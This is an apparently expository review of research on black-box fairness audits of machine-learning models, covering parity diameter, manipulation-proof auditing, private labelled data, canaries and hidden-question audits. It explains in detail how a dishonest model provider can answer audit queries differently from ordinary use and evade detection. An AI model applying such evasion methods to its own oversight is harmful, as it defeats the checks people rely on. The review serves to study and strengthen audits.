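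The number of queries grows with 1/ε for that sensitivity to small changes, but with 1/ε² for the parity gap. Random sampling also scales with 1/ε² for the parity gap, so any advantage there has to come from the constants. In the experiments, the method had a lower average error than random sampling in all nine combinations of dataset and model. On COMPAS with logistic regression, its error was 0.006, against 0.077 for random sampling. On a dataset about drug use, its error was 0.220 against 0.254, and 0.220 is too large to be useful. Some of the figures look doubtful, because the errors for neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees) are exactly the same on COMPAS as on the student data.

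Ajarra and colleagues call their Fourier auditor manipulation-proof, but they define the term differently from Yan and Zhang, who require every replacement model that repeats the audit answers to be harmless. Ajarra and colleagues show that a very large set of models shares nearly the same gap, so the provider has many harmless replacements to choose from. Their auditor doesn't rule out a switch to a model outside that set. It can therefore estimate the gap accurately without knowing the hypothesis class, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate will still hold after the provider changes the model.

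Yan and Zhang's guarantee can also be too strict. A bank may have good reasons to replace a linear rule with a neural network, and an audit that ties it to the old model makes that difficult. In Ajarra and Basu (2026), *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, the auditor knows nothing about the original class. Instead, the provider declares the class it plans to move to and supplies a random sample of cases with its current decisions. The auditor can then look for just one model in the new class with the same parity gap as the current model, or try to identify all such models.

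To find one, the auditor needs a number of cases that grows with 1/ε² and with the variety of ways in which the new class can treat the two groups. This variety never exceeds the VC dimension and may be smaller. For example, two applicants from one group and one from the other can receive eight combinations of decisions, but these produce only five different parity gaps. Ajarra and Basu prove that the task is impossible if the VC dimension of the new class is infinite.

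The paper tests the idea by replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the error in the gap was about 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the student data, although the paper's text puts it below 0.005. The share of candidate replacements that preserved the gap ranged from none to one in eight, which suggests that an ordinary update is quite likely to make an old audit result obsolete. The auditor gains a list of acceptable updates, but still needs a way to check that the provider deploys one of them.

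Later in the year, the same researchers returned to a known hypothesis class and changed the form of the query. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the auditor submits one applicant from each group and learns only the difference between the two decisions. An answer of 0 hides whether the bank approved both or refused both, so the provider reveals less about its model. An answer of 1 or −1 still reveals both decisions.

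This version also tolerates some false answers. The auditor repeats each query with similar pairs of applicants and takes the most common answer. On COMPAS with a linear model, the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 when the provider could falsify each answer with a probability of up to 40 per cent. The method assumes that similar pairs usually get the same true answer, and that the chance of a false answer stays below one half for every query, whatever the true answer is. A bank that always turns the same two refusals into approvals breaks the second assumption.

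## Why knowing the hypothesis class is not enough

If the auditor knows that the bank uses a single income cutoff, four queries are enough. Few companies make important decisions with a rule that simple, and with more flexible models the advantage shrinks or disappears. This is the central claim of the 2024 paper by Godinot and colleagues, who kept Yan and Zhang's rules for the audit and worked out how far a provider could still move after it. Their argument runs as follows:

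1. Under these rules, the provider may declare any hypothesis class it likes and may change its model after the audit. (This is an assumption.)
2. If the class contains every possible way of deciding on the applicants, no method of choosing queries beats random sampling. (This is a theorem.)
3. Modern models come close to such a class, because they can reproduce any set of audit answers and still do what the provider wants elsewhere. (The support is partly a theorem and partly experiments.)
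4. A provider can adopt such a model at little cost in accuracy. (The support is experimental.)

They conclude that black-box access is too little for regulation, even when the regulator knows the hypothesis class.

### A class that contains every labelling

Suppose 1,000 people might apply to the bank, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and the bank's hypothesis class contains every combination of approvals and refusals for them. The auditor queries the bank's decisions for 50 people from each group. The bank approves 35 in group A and 20 in group B, so the measured gap in approval rates is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

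The auditor knows nothing about the other 900 decisions, because in this class a decision about one applicant has no bearing on any other. After the audit, the bank could go to either extreme:

- It approves everyone else in group A and refuses everyone else in group B. The approval rates become 97 and 4 per cent, for a gap of 0.93.
- It refuses everyone else in group A and approves everyone else in group B. The rates become 7 and 94 per cent, for a gap of −0.87.

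The parity diameter is therefore 0.93 + 0.87 = 1.8. The largest possible value is 2, the distance between a bank that approves only group A and one that approves only group B.

The general proof has the same form. Let a and b be the shares of groups A and B that the auditor has queried. All models in the version space agree on the queried people, so these people contribute the same amount, F, to every model's gap. The unqueried people in group A can add anything from 0 to 1 − a, and those in group B can subtract anything from 0 to 1 − b. Since the class contains every labelling, both extremes are available to the bank:

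- largest gap = F + (1 − a)
- smallest gap = F − (1 − b)
- parity diameter = (1 − a) + (1 − b) = 2 − a − b

F and the answers cancel out, so the diameter depends only on the number of people queried in each group. By this theorem, which Godinot and colleagues call "No need to aim", an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers gets the same diameter as one who queries the same number of people in each group at random.

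Despite the theorem, the measured 0.3 is still a fair estimate of the current model's gap, within the usual sampling error. But the auditor has no assurance about the next model. To bring the diameter down to 0.1 in a pool of 10,000 applicants, half from each group, the auditor would have to query 9,500 of them. If the bank keeps receiving new applicants, the queried share is close to zero and the diameter is close to 2.

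"Random sampling" here means drawing at random within each group, in numbers that the auditor sets. Each query lowers the diameter by one divided by the size of the group it is drawn from, so a query in the smaller group lowers it more. With 300 people in group A and 700 in group B, dividing 300 queries in proportion to group size leaves a diameter of 1.4, while using all 300 on group A leaves 1.0.

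There is one kind of aiming that the theorem does not rule out. The parity diameter counts movement in both directions, but an auditor may worry only that the bank will make an existing gap worse. Verma and colleagues prove that, for two groups of equal size and a provider that can produce any labelling, the possible increase after the best audit is

(N − B) / size of each group

where B is the number of queries and N is the number of people whose decisions the bank would want to flip. These are the people it refuses in the favoured group and the people it approves in the other. If the bank's approval rates over the whole pool are 70 and 40 per cent, N is 150 + 200 = 350. An auditor who spends all 100 queries on these people limits the increase to 250/500 = 0.5, so the gap can rise to 0.8 instead of 0.93. The diameter is still 1.8, because the bank now has more room at the other end.

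To do this, the auditor would have to guess the bank's decisions before asking. The resulting audit set would also give a badly distorted estimate of the current gap. Verma and colleagues show that an auditor who also wants an accurate estimate gets less protection, because some queries must go to people whose decisions the bank doesn't want to change.

### A model with limited memory

Real models can't produce every labelling of a large population. To see what happens below that limit, Godinot and colleagues analyse an artificial model that they call a dictionary. It stores decisions for a limited number of people and refuses everyone else. The memory therefore caps the number of approvals, and every approval the auditor finds uses up one place. If r places remain, the parity diameter is

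min(unqueried in A, r) / size of A + min(unqueried in B, r) / size of B

because the bank could spend the remaining places on approving people in group A or on approving people in group B.

Their example has 1,000 people, 300 in group A and 700 in group B. The formula gives the following diameters if the auditor sends 300 queries and every answer is a refusal:

| Memory | Before the audit | 300 queries in proportion to the groups | All 300 queries in group A |
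|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

With a memory of 500, the diameter is still 0.71 even if the auditor queries nearly a third of the population in the best possible way. (The paper's text puts the best result at about 1, which does not match its own formula.) With a memory of 1,000, the dictionary can store everyone, and the last row shows the theorem's result.

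When the memory is small, the auditor benefits from choosing queries well. Suppose the dictionary has 200 places and the bank uses all of them to approve 200 people. An auditor who happened to query exactly those people would know that the bank must refuse everyone else, so the diameter would be 0. If the auditor instead queried 200 people in group A and got only refusals, the diameter would be 0.62. Knowing the class helps here because a decision about one person limits the possible decisions about others. As the memory grows, each decision limits the others less, so choosing queries well helps less.

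### Models that memorise and still generalise

A dictionary would be a bad loan model because it refuses every applicant it has not stored. But many real models can memorise their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases, which researchers call benign overfitting. Godinot and colleagues use this property to extend their theorem to hypothesis classes that do not contain every labelling.

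Their condition is that, for any audit set up to some maximum size and any answers on it, the class contains a model that gives those answers and also matches a chosen target on all but a share ε of the remaining inputs. Here the target is group membership. Two models can therefore give the same answers on the audit set while, outside it, one approves almost everyone in group A and refuses almost everyone in group B, and the other does the reverse.

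The bound they derive from this is too weak to be useful. With s for the share of the whole population that the auditor has queried, it reads

parity diameter ≥ a + b − 2s − 2ε(1 − s)

For two equal groups, with 10 per cent of each queried and an error of 5 per cent, the bound is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.09 = −0.09. A diameter is never negative, so the bound gives no information. When the groups are equal in size, it can never be positive, however the auditor samples. The thesis by Godinot repeats the bound and its proof unchanged. The bound is weak because the proof multiplies each group's contribution by that group's share of the population, which is valid but halves the value when the groups are equal.

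Counting the errors directly gives a much better bound. In the pool of 1,000, the auditor has left 900 people unqueried, and a model with a 5 per cent error gets 45 of them wrong. Each mistake moves the gap by 1/500, so all 45 move it by 0.09. The largest gap falls from 0.93 to 0.84, and the smallest rises from −0.87 to −0.78. The diameter is therefore at least 0.84 + 0.78 = 1.62. For any two groups of equal size,

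parity diameter ≥ (1 − a + 1 − b) × (1 − 2ε)

which here is 1.8 × 0.9. If the groups are unequal, the mistakes might all fall in the smaller one, where each counts for more. With 300 and 700 people and the same shares, the bound is 1.5.

The repaired bound supports Godinot and colleagues' argument, but not quite their inference that no strategy can beat random sampling against such a class. The bound shows only that the diameter is at least 1.62, and the diameter can't exceed the 1.8 that applies when the class contains everything. A clever choice of queries might therefore reduce the diameter by up to 0.18. That wouldn't make the audit useful, since a diameter of 1.62 is about as useless as one of 1.8.

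The size of ε matters more, and it depends on how well a model can tell the two groups apart. Some applications reveal the group almost perfectly, for instance through an address or first name. If the best model in the class could sort only 70 per cent of the unqueried people correctly, the bound would fall to 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72, and at 50 per cent it would be zero. Godinot and colleagues apply their result to "large models currently used in production", but they measure neither ε nor the maximum size of the audit set for any production model.

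### Capacity in real models

To test the argument on models that people do use, they needed a measure of flexibility, or capacity. The VC dimension is difficult to estimate in practice, so they chose Rademacher complexity. The idea is to replace the true labels with coin flips and see how many of them the best model in the class can reproduce. Coin flips contain no pattern, so a class can do well only by memorising. With flips σᵢ and decisions h(xᵢ) both written as +1 or −1, the complexity on m inputs is

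R = average over coin flips of [ max over models h of (1/m) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

A class whose best model matches 75 per cent of the flips scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A class that can reproduce any sequence scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The capacity is the average of R over samples of different sizes.

The experiments covered four families of models: linear models, perceptrons (a simple early kind of neural network), decision trees, and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. The researchers tried about 500 settings, such as the maximum depth of a tree, and treated each setting as a hypothesis class of its own. They used three datasets:

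- the student data, with 395 students
- COMPAS, with 6,172 defendants
- AdultIncome, with 22,268 people whose income a model has to place above or below 50,000 dollars

For each class, they trained a model in the ordinary way and drew random audit sets, each containing 10 per cent of the data. They then estimated the parity diameter with Yan and Zhang's search for extreme models and averaged it over 15 audit sets.

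On all three datasets, the diameter rose with capacity. On the student and income data, the most flexible tree-based classes reached a capacity of 1, and their diameters came close to the theoretical maximum. A provider that picks one of these classes forces the auditor to query most of the population. The effect was weaker on COMPAS, where no class had a capacity above 0.2. One possible reason is that many defendants in the records have identical features, so a model must give them the same decision.

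Capacity also depends on how much data there is to fit. Linear models and perceptrons were easy to audit on the two larger datasets at every setting. On the student data, with 43 features for 395 students, they could fit much more of the data and were harder to audit. An auditor who knows only that a model is linear therefore can't tell whether a small audit will be adequate.

For classes of medium capacity, the diameter varied a good deal from one random audit set to the next, so some sets constrained the provider much better than others. An auditor who could find the more constraining sets would do better than random sampling. The order of the classes from easiest to hardest stayed much the same when the size of the audit set changed.

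The experiments included no large neural networks. Godinot and colleagues note that tree-based models still tend to outperform neural networks on tabular data, which makes trees a sensible choice for a study of loans or reoffending. For image and language models, the argument relies on the theory and on the well-known ability of large neural networks to memorise.

### What flexibility costs the provider

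A provider might avoid the most flexible classes because they make worse predictions. Godinot and colleagues call their measure of this deterrent the cost of exhaustion. Within a family such as decision trees, it is the best test accuracy achievable in any class minus the best achievable in the class with the largest average diameter.

Choosing the most manipulable settings lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in all but two of the twelve combinations of family and dataset. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the student data. Trees lost the most accuracy, since a very deep tree tends to fit noise and then does worse on new cases. Linear models mostly lost the least, but this is little cause for concern because the most flexible linear class was hardly more flexible than the others. Boosted trees are the worrying family because they covered almost the whole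 range of capacity on the student data, and their most manipulable settings lost very little accuracy.

The cost of exhaustion compares the most accurate model in each class, while the parity diameter comes from the models with the most extreme gaps. Those extreme models had to match the audit answers but met no other accuracy requirement. The figure of one percentage point is therefore the accuracy a bank loses by choosing a class that contains the extreme models. The bank might lose much more accuracy if it cheated by using one of them. For example, a bank that approved only group A would turn away many good customers and lend to many bad ones.

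The researchers have less extreme cheating in mind. *Under manipulations, are there AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Tredan and Taïani, 2024), a short summary for general readers, describes a provider that wants the most accurate model and sees fairness as a distraction. Once it has passed the audit, it goes back to its accurate model. The gap after the audit is then the accurate model's gap, which could be much smaller than the diameter allows. A more informative experiment would search only among models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The paper does not include this experiment, so how much unfairness a profitable model could hide remains open.

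### Could the auditor insist on a simpler model?

The paper's most encouraging result concerns honest providers. The researchers chose settings as a careful engineer would, using cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held back from training. On COMPAS and the income data, the selected classes had low capacity in every model family, and a random audit of 10 per cent of the data left a diameter close to zero. The results on the student data were mixed.

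Knowing the class was therefore enough for the two larger datasets. Random queries limited the provider's freedom, and the auditor could tell from the declared class how little was left. The problem is that the rules let the provider choose any class. An auditor with the power to reject classes could cap their capacity. It could estimate a class's capacity without seeing the provider's model, by training models of the declared type on random labels. On these datasets, such a cap would rarely exclude a model that an honest provider wanted.

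A cap on memorisation suits models that make loan decisions better than language or image models, which owe much of their usefulness to their size. Nobody could meet a strict cap and still offer a good chatbot.

The other weakness is that the auditor has to trust the declaration. Suppose the bank declares a single income cutoff but runs a large neural network that imitates a cutoff on the audit set. Every answer fits the declared class, so the auditor reports a tiny diameter, even though the bank has all the freedom of the neural network. Queries can't confirm that a declaration is true, though they can expose a false one when some answers contradict it. The theorem then applies to whatever models the bank can deploy, not just those in the class it declares.

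Ajarra and Basu find the framework too strict. They argue that a manipulation-proof audit needs about as many queries as reconstructing the model would, so a provider that keeps its audit answers unchanged must keep essentially the same model. This isn't true of the single cutoff, but many other cases present an uncomfortable choice. With a simple class, the guarantee may prevent legitimate improvements, and with a flexible class, the auditor can't get the guarantee.

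### In what sense the class is necessary

An auditor who knows nothing about the hypothesis class must treat every labelling as possible, and then no strategy beats random sampling. Godinot and colleagues conclude from their theorem that knowing the class is "necessary (but not sufficient)" for more efficient manipulation-proof audits.

The claim that knowing the hypothesis class is "necessary" applies to the parity diameter, not to accuracy, so the Fourier auditor's successes without the class don't contradict it. The auditor also doesn't have to know the class itself, because any information that rules out some labellings would break the theorem's assumption. For example, a regulator who knew that the bank never refuses anyone with an income above 100,000 could leave those applicants out of the audit and would start with a smaller diameter. Godinot's thesis likewise treats the hypothesis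 class as one of several kinds of prior knowledge.

### What if the bank can't swap its model?

The theorem matters only if the bank can replace its model after the audit. If something prevented that, such as a cryptographic commitment to the model, the other models in the version space could no longer invalidate the result. The auditor would then need only an accurate estimate, and a few thousand random queries are enough to get one.

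In the framework, the auditor also repeats only its old questions after the audit, but an auditor could ask new ones. If the bank had moved from a gap of 0.3 to one of 0.8, a fresh random sample of a few dozen applicants from each group would very probably reveal it. Verma and colleagues list repeated audits and monitoring after deployment as future work. Repeated audits cost the auditor more and don't cover the periods between them, but they don't require knowledge of the hypothesis class. The theorem is therefore better read as a case against one-off certificates than against black-box audits in general.

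Fresh questions help only if the bank answers them truthfully. If the bank can falsify its answers, as in the later paper by Godinot and colleagues, it does not need to swap models.

A simple hypothesis class offers some protection against such lies, as it does against later changes. Suppose the bank with the single cutoff refuses an applicant with an income of 35,000 but, to improve its figures for group B, falsely tells the auditor it would approve one with 25,000. No cutoff produces both answers, so the auditor knows the bank has either lied or declared the wrong class. If the class contains every labelling, any set of answers is consistent with it, and the auditor can't catch the bank this way.

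### From the theorem to the policy

Godinot and colleagues conclude by recommending that regulators get more than black-box access to AI models, or look into audits based on certificates, in which the provider supplies evidence of fairness that is easy to check. The theorem doesn't establish this recommendation, though it is reasonable. The theorem compares ways of choosing queries and doesn't show whether weights, training data or certificates would do any better. Its proof also concerns yes/no decisions and measures that, like the demographic parity gap, are a difference between two rates. The researchers describe manipulation-proof audits of other properties, such as privacy, as an open problem.

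It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Godinot suggests that they may differ less from classifiers than it seems, because evaluators often reduce text generation to questions with a fixed set of answers, as in multiple-choice tests. The defences he developed for classifiers might then apply directly, and if so, the limits would too. A language model can memorise the answers to a test of a few thousand questions, while users could ask a practically unlimited number of other questions.

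In the conclusion of the thesis, Godinot also goes beyond the paper and infers from the same results that robust audits require access to data, whether the provider's own or from elsewhere. The results show only that a declared hypothesis class gives little protection when the provider can pick a flexible one and change its model later. Data might provide the missing protection by narrowing the set of models that the auditor has to consider plausible. But a commitment that stopped the bank from changing its model would protect the result of an honest audit without giving the auditor any data.

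## Independent labelled data and hidden questions

An auditor can't tell from a bank's answers alone whether they are false, and with a flexible hypothesis class almost any set of answers looks possible. The auditor can do better by getting the right answers from someone else. For the loan audit, a credit bureau might know which applicants later repaid a loan. For a system that removes harmful posts, the auditor could ask a panel of people which posts break the rules.

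### What the auditor expects

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) describes what the auditor knows beforehand as a set of models, called the auditor prior, which contains every model the auditor would accept as honest. This set could be the declared hypothesis class, or all models that resemble one the auditor has trained on public data.

When the answers arrive, the auditor checks whether they are fair and whether a model in the prior could have produced them. If no such model exists, the auditor concludes that the provider has lied. The framework rests on two assumptions:

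- The provider's real model belongs to the prior, so an honest provider never looks dishonest.
- At least one model in the prior is fair. Otherwise the auditor would know that the provider was unfair without asking it anything.

A prior gives no protection if the provider knows it. The provider also knows the fairness rule, so it can search for a model that satisfies both, and the second assumption guarantees that one exists. It can then send the auditor that model's answers, pass both checks, and keep using its unfair model for everyone else.

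Suppose, for example, that the bank with a single income cutoff really uses 60,000, which produces a gap of 0.5. If it answers every question as though the cutoff were 8,000, it appears to approve everyone in group A and 90 per cent of group B. The apparent gap is then 0.1, so the bank passes, and all its answers fit the class it declared. The theorem about flexible classes concerned providers that change their models after the audit, but this trick works during the audit, even with a class as simple as a single cutoff.

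The theorem covers a bad case for the auditor, in which the provider recognises all the questions and sees them all before answering any. It also applies to published test data. If a regulator checks a provider against a public dataset, or a language model against a benchmark with a public answer key, the provider can look up the expected answers.

An auditor who knew the cutoff bank's customers would still suspect its answers, because few banks lend to people who earn 8,000 a year. That suspicion would come from knowledge about loans, not from the declared class.

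### A private set of labelled cases

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore give the auditor a private dataset of cases labelled with their correct answers. The prior consists of all models whose error on these cases is below a threshold. The auditor sends the cases to the provider without the labels, measures the parity gap in the answers, and counts how many answers disagree with the labels.

Suppose the auditor has 200 past applicants, 100 from each group, and knows who repaid. The auditor will accept up to 30 errors. The bank's real model makes 20 errors and has a gap of 0.3, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the bank must change 20 answers to pass. It turns 20 refusals in group B into approvals.

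If the bank knew the labels, it would first change its answers for the people it had wrongly refused. Suppose there are eight of them in group B. Changing those answers removes eight errors, and changing twelve correct refusals adds twelve, so the total is 24 errors and the bank passes, which illustrates the public-prior theorem.

Without the labels, the bank's best guess at them is the output of its own model, which it trained on similar data to predict the same thing. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore take the best manipulation to be the fair set of answers that differs least from the honest ones. Geometrically, the provider projects its model onto the set of fair models. Engineers solve the same problem when they repair an unfair model with as little loss of accuracy as possible, but the cheating provider applies the repair only to the audit set and keeps using the original model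 for its customers.

Such labels aren't always available. A credit bureau can record repayments only for people who received a loan. If every lender refused an applicant, nobody knows whether that person would have repaid, and auditors checking for discrimination should be most concerned about these applicants.

### The geometry of detection

To calculate the chance of detection, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues treat n answers as a point in n-dimensional space. Each coordinate represents one applicant and ranges from 0 for a refusal to 1 for an approval. The auditor's labels form another point. The prior is a ball of radius τ around that point and contains every set of answers close enough to the labels to seem honest.

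The fair answers form a flat surface, or hyperplane, because setting the gap to zero gives a single linear equation. The distance δ from the labels to this hyperplane reflects how unequal the two groups' true outcomes are, and it is zero if both groups repay at the same rate.

The bank's honest answers lie somewhere in the ball. To cheat, the bank moves them at right angles onto the fair plane, which cuts the ball in a disc of radius √(τ² − δ²). The moved answers always look fair, but if they land outside the disc, they have too many errors to look honest. The bank therefore escapes detection if its honest answers started inside the cylinder that passes through the disc at right angles to the plane.

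The part of the ball inside this cylinder has a straight section of length 2δ and a rounded cap at each end. If the honest answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, then

chance of detection = 1 − (straight section + two caps) / ball

where each term is a volume. Standard formulas for these volumes give

1 − (1/Wₙ) × [ ∫ sinⁿθ dθ from 0 to arccos(δ/τ) + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2) ]

where Wₙ is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to π/2. The integral inside the brackets comes from the caps and the other term from the straight section.

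This report uses a plus sign inside the brackets to correct the minus sign that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues print and Godinot repeats in the thesis. Their proof subtracts both volumes correctly until the last step, where they get the sign wrong while taking out a common factor. For n = 10 and δ/τ = 0.5, the minus sign gives a probability of 1.27, which is impossible, while the plus sign gives 0.56.

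The case n = 3 is easy to check by hand. The part of the ball outside the cylinder is a ring with volume (4/3)πδ³, and the whole ball has volume (4/3)πτ³, so the chance of detection must be (δ/τ)³. When δ is half of τ, the corrected formula gives the right value, 0.125, while the printed one gives 1.25.

The slip also spoils a lower bound that the researchers derive from the formula. For n = 10 and δ/τ = 0.1, they put the chance of detection at 0.247 or more, but the corrected value is only 0.0076. Godinot uses the bound to advise that large audit sets should have labels close to parity, though not exactly at parity. The corrected formula gives no support for this advice, because the chance of detection always rises with δ/τ:

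| δ/τ | 10 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Both extreme cases still hold after the correction. If the labels are perfectly fair, δ is zero and the auditor never catches the bank, because moving towards the fair plane can only bring the answers closer to the labels. If δ equals τ, the plane only touches the ball and the auditor always catches the bank. But then no model inside the ball is fair, which breaks the framework's second assumption and means the auditor could have condemned the bank without an audit.

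The table makes large audits look very safe, but this depends on the assumption that every position in the ball is equally likely. In a thousand dimensions, more than 99.9 per cent of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1 per cent of its radius, so the assumption implies that an honest bank's model is almost always very close to the error threshold, where nearly any change pushes it over. A bank with a better model could cheat to some extent without crossing the threshold.

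Another simplification, allowing fractional changes to answers, works in the auditor's favour. The shortest way to remove a gap of 0.2 among 200 applicants is to change every answer by 0.1, a distance of 1.4. A bank that can only say yes or no must change 20 answers completely, a distance of about 4.5. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that the auditor can always calculate its chance of success in advance, but with these two simplifications, the formula is more useful for seeing which factors matter than for predicting the outcome of a real audit.

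### How much a provider could hide

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also simulated audits on two datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. A small neural network judged whether each person was smiling or had high cheekbones, and the researchers compared men with women. ACSEmployment contains census records, here from Minnesota in 2018. Boosted trees and logistic regression predicted whether each person had a job, and the researchers compared people recorded as white with everyone else.

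The manipulations were four standard methods for repairing unfair models, applied to the answers on the audit set. The provider could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups, and nearly all the methods could hide the original model's unfairness completely. Even the honest models disagreed with the labels in roughly 10 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the task and model, so no single error threshold would suit every audit.

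The researchers then set a separate threshold for each task, equal to the lowest error that any of their trained models had achieved. They increased the audit set from 100 to 5,000 cases and measured the largest gap the provider could hide without crossing the threshold. This gap shrank to zero for smiling, but for high cheekbones and both employment models, the provider could still hide some unfairness even with 5,000 cases.

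That threshold is about as strict as an auditor could justify. An honest provider whose model is slightly worse than the best one known would exceed it and appear dishonest. The framework avoids such false accusations only by assuming that the honest model always meets the threshold. A real auditor would have to set a looser threshold, which a dishonest provider could exploit.

Godinot attributes the difference between the tasks to label noise. People mostly agree on whether someone in a photograph is smiling, but they differ on which cheekbones count as high. Employment is noisy because two people with the same recorded characteristics may differ in whether they have a job. This explanation is a hypothesis, since the researchers did not vary the noise alone.

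Simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose one of the bank's decisions has a probability p of matching the label. Reversing it adds an error with probability p and removes one with probability 1 − p, so on average it adds

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 errors.

If the bank is 90 per cent sure of each of the 20 refusals it reverses, it adds 16 errors on average. Its total rises from 20 to 36, above the limit of 30, and the auditor catches it. If the bank instead reverses 20 borderline refusals, each with a 55 per cent chance of being right, it adds only two errors on average and passes with a total of 22. ROC mitigation, one of the two most effective manipulations in the experiments, works in a similar way by changing the decisions the model is least sure about.

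A larger audit set doesn't solve this. With 20,000 applicants and the same rates, the bank makes 2,000 errors when it answers honestly and is allowed 3,000. Reversing 2,000 borderline refusals adds about 200 errors. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but the number of extra errors allowed and the number of borderline cases grow with it.

Private labels therefore work best when the right answer is clear and good models rarely get it wrong. Decisions about people tend to be much noisier. In a later experiment by Godinot and colleagues, boosted trees correctly predicted reoffending for only about two-thirds of the defendants in the COMPAS dataset. An auditor who tolerated that many errors would give a dishonest provider plenty of room to manipulate its answers undetected.

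### Canaries

A canary is an audit input whose true answer the auditor already knows from another source. The auditor mixes a few canaries in with the ordinary questions. A single changed answer to a canary can be enough to catch a provider, whereas counting errors across the whole audit set catches a provider only if it changes many answers.

The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues gives the chance that at least one canary exposes the provider as

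1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where the provider changes m of its n answers, the auditor has k canaries, and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary. In the balanced audit of 400 applications, two false answers were enough to hide an excess of 0.01. Five canaries would catch the bank about 2.5 per cent of the time, even if it never recognised one. Fifty would catch it about 22 per cent of the time.

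The formula requires the auditor to know what the provider's real system would answer, which isn't always the correct answer. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could get canary answers from crowd workers or from the provider's own public interface, but crowd workers can only judge what is correct. If a model is right 66 per cent of the time, as theirs was on COMPAS with gender as the protected attribute, an honest provider would disagree with at least one of five correctly labelled canaries 87 per cent of the time. The auditor would then need to go back to counting errors and deal with label noise.

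Answers from the public interface avoid this problem if the provider doesn't know that an auditor collected them. If they differ from the answers given in the audit, the provider is treating the audit differently from ordinary use, as long as the system always answers the same question the same way and hasn't changed in the meantime.

### An audit that hides its questions

Reliable canaries are scarce and expensive. Godinot and colleagues therefore try to make the provider change more answers, so that a few canaries have a better chance. In their protocol, which they call an oblivious audit, the provider answers many more questions than the auditor reads and never learns which answers the auditor has chosen:

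1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of cases.
2. The provider runs its system on the whole pool and stores the answers in a table.
3. It sends the auditor a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the table.
4. The auditor picks an audit set at random from the pool, adds its canaries, and retrieves those answers without revealing its choices.
5. It calculates the parity gap and checks the canaries.

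Step 4 uses private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing to the owner which entry was read. Suppose the table holds the four answers 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, with a 1 in the third position, and encrypts each number. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, which the encryption allows without exposing the numbers. The provider then sends back the encrypted total. Only the auditor can decrypt it, and the result is 0, the third answer.

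Godinot and colleagues use a version called VeriSimplePIR, which also lets the auditor check that the provider is using the table it committed to. The overhead is low. One retrieval from a 128-kibibyte table, which is enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, takes around a millisecond and transfers about 8 kibibytes. A retrieval from an 8-gibibyte table takes 3.6 seconds. The provider does not have to modify its model, because the cryptography handles only the finished answers.

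The researchers tested the idea on COMPAS, a set of credit card records, and HateDay, a collection of posts from Twitter. They trained boosted trees for each task and set the tolerance at half the model's true gap. In every case, the audit set was half the size of the pool. The table shows how often 50 canaries would catch the provider, assuming that it recognises a canary one time in five:

| Data and groups | True gap | Changes, known audit set | Changes, hidden audit set | Caught, known | Caught, hidden |
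|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit cards, age | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

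These percentages come from putting the numbers of changes into the canary formula. The researchers did not run the audits on a provider that was trying to pass them with the least effort.

HateDay is the weak case because the gap is small and the smaller language group makes up only 8 per cent of the pool. The provider can therefore close the gap by changing 26 of the 36,450 answers, and fifty canaries will almost certainly miss those changes.

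The auditor could improve these odds by placing the canaries more carefully. The provider needs to change the fewest answers if it changes only those in the smaller group, which has 3,038 members. If all 50 canaries came from that group, the same formula would give a detection rate of about 29 per cent. The provider might respond by changing answers in the larger group instead, though it would need to change about eleven times as many. With 25 canaries in each group, the rate would be about 16 per cent whichever group the provider chose. Godinot and colleagues recommend balancing the audit set between the groups but don't calculate the effect of balancing the canaries.

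### How many answers must the provider change?

The detection rates in the table depend on how many changes a provider facing a hidden audit set would make. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with a chosen probability by making

(gap on the pool − tolerance + margin) × size of the smaller group in the pool

changes, rounded up. The margin allows for chance differences between the pool and the audit set. It equals √(2 ln(4/ρ)/s), where ρ is the risk of failure the provider accepts and s is the size of the smaller group in the audit set.

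The paper presents this number as how many changes the protocol forces the provider to make. The theorem proves only that this many changes are enough to pass, so a provider might pass with fewer. The number could therefore overstate the amount of cheating and the chance of catching it.

The margin is often very large. With 200 applicants in each group and a 5 per cent risk of failure, it is 0.21, about twice the tolerance of 0.1 in the loan example. The bank would need an absolute gap below zero, which is impossible. The condition can be met only if the smaller group in the audit set has at least 877 members.

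The same thing happens in all seven rows of the table, even though the researchers let the provider accept a 20 per cent risk of failure. They therefore assume that the provider's best option is to close the whole gap in the pool. When the provider knows the audit set, they assume it closes only half the gap, because that is enough to pass.

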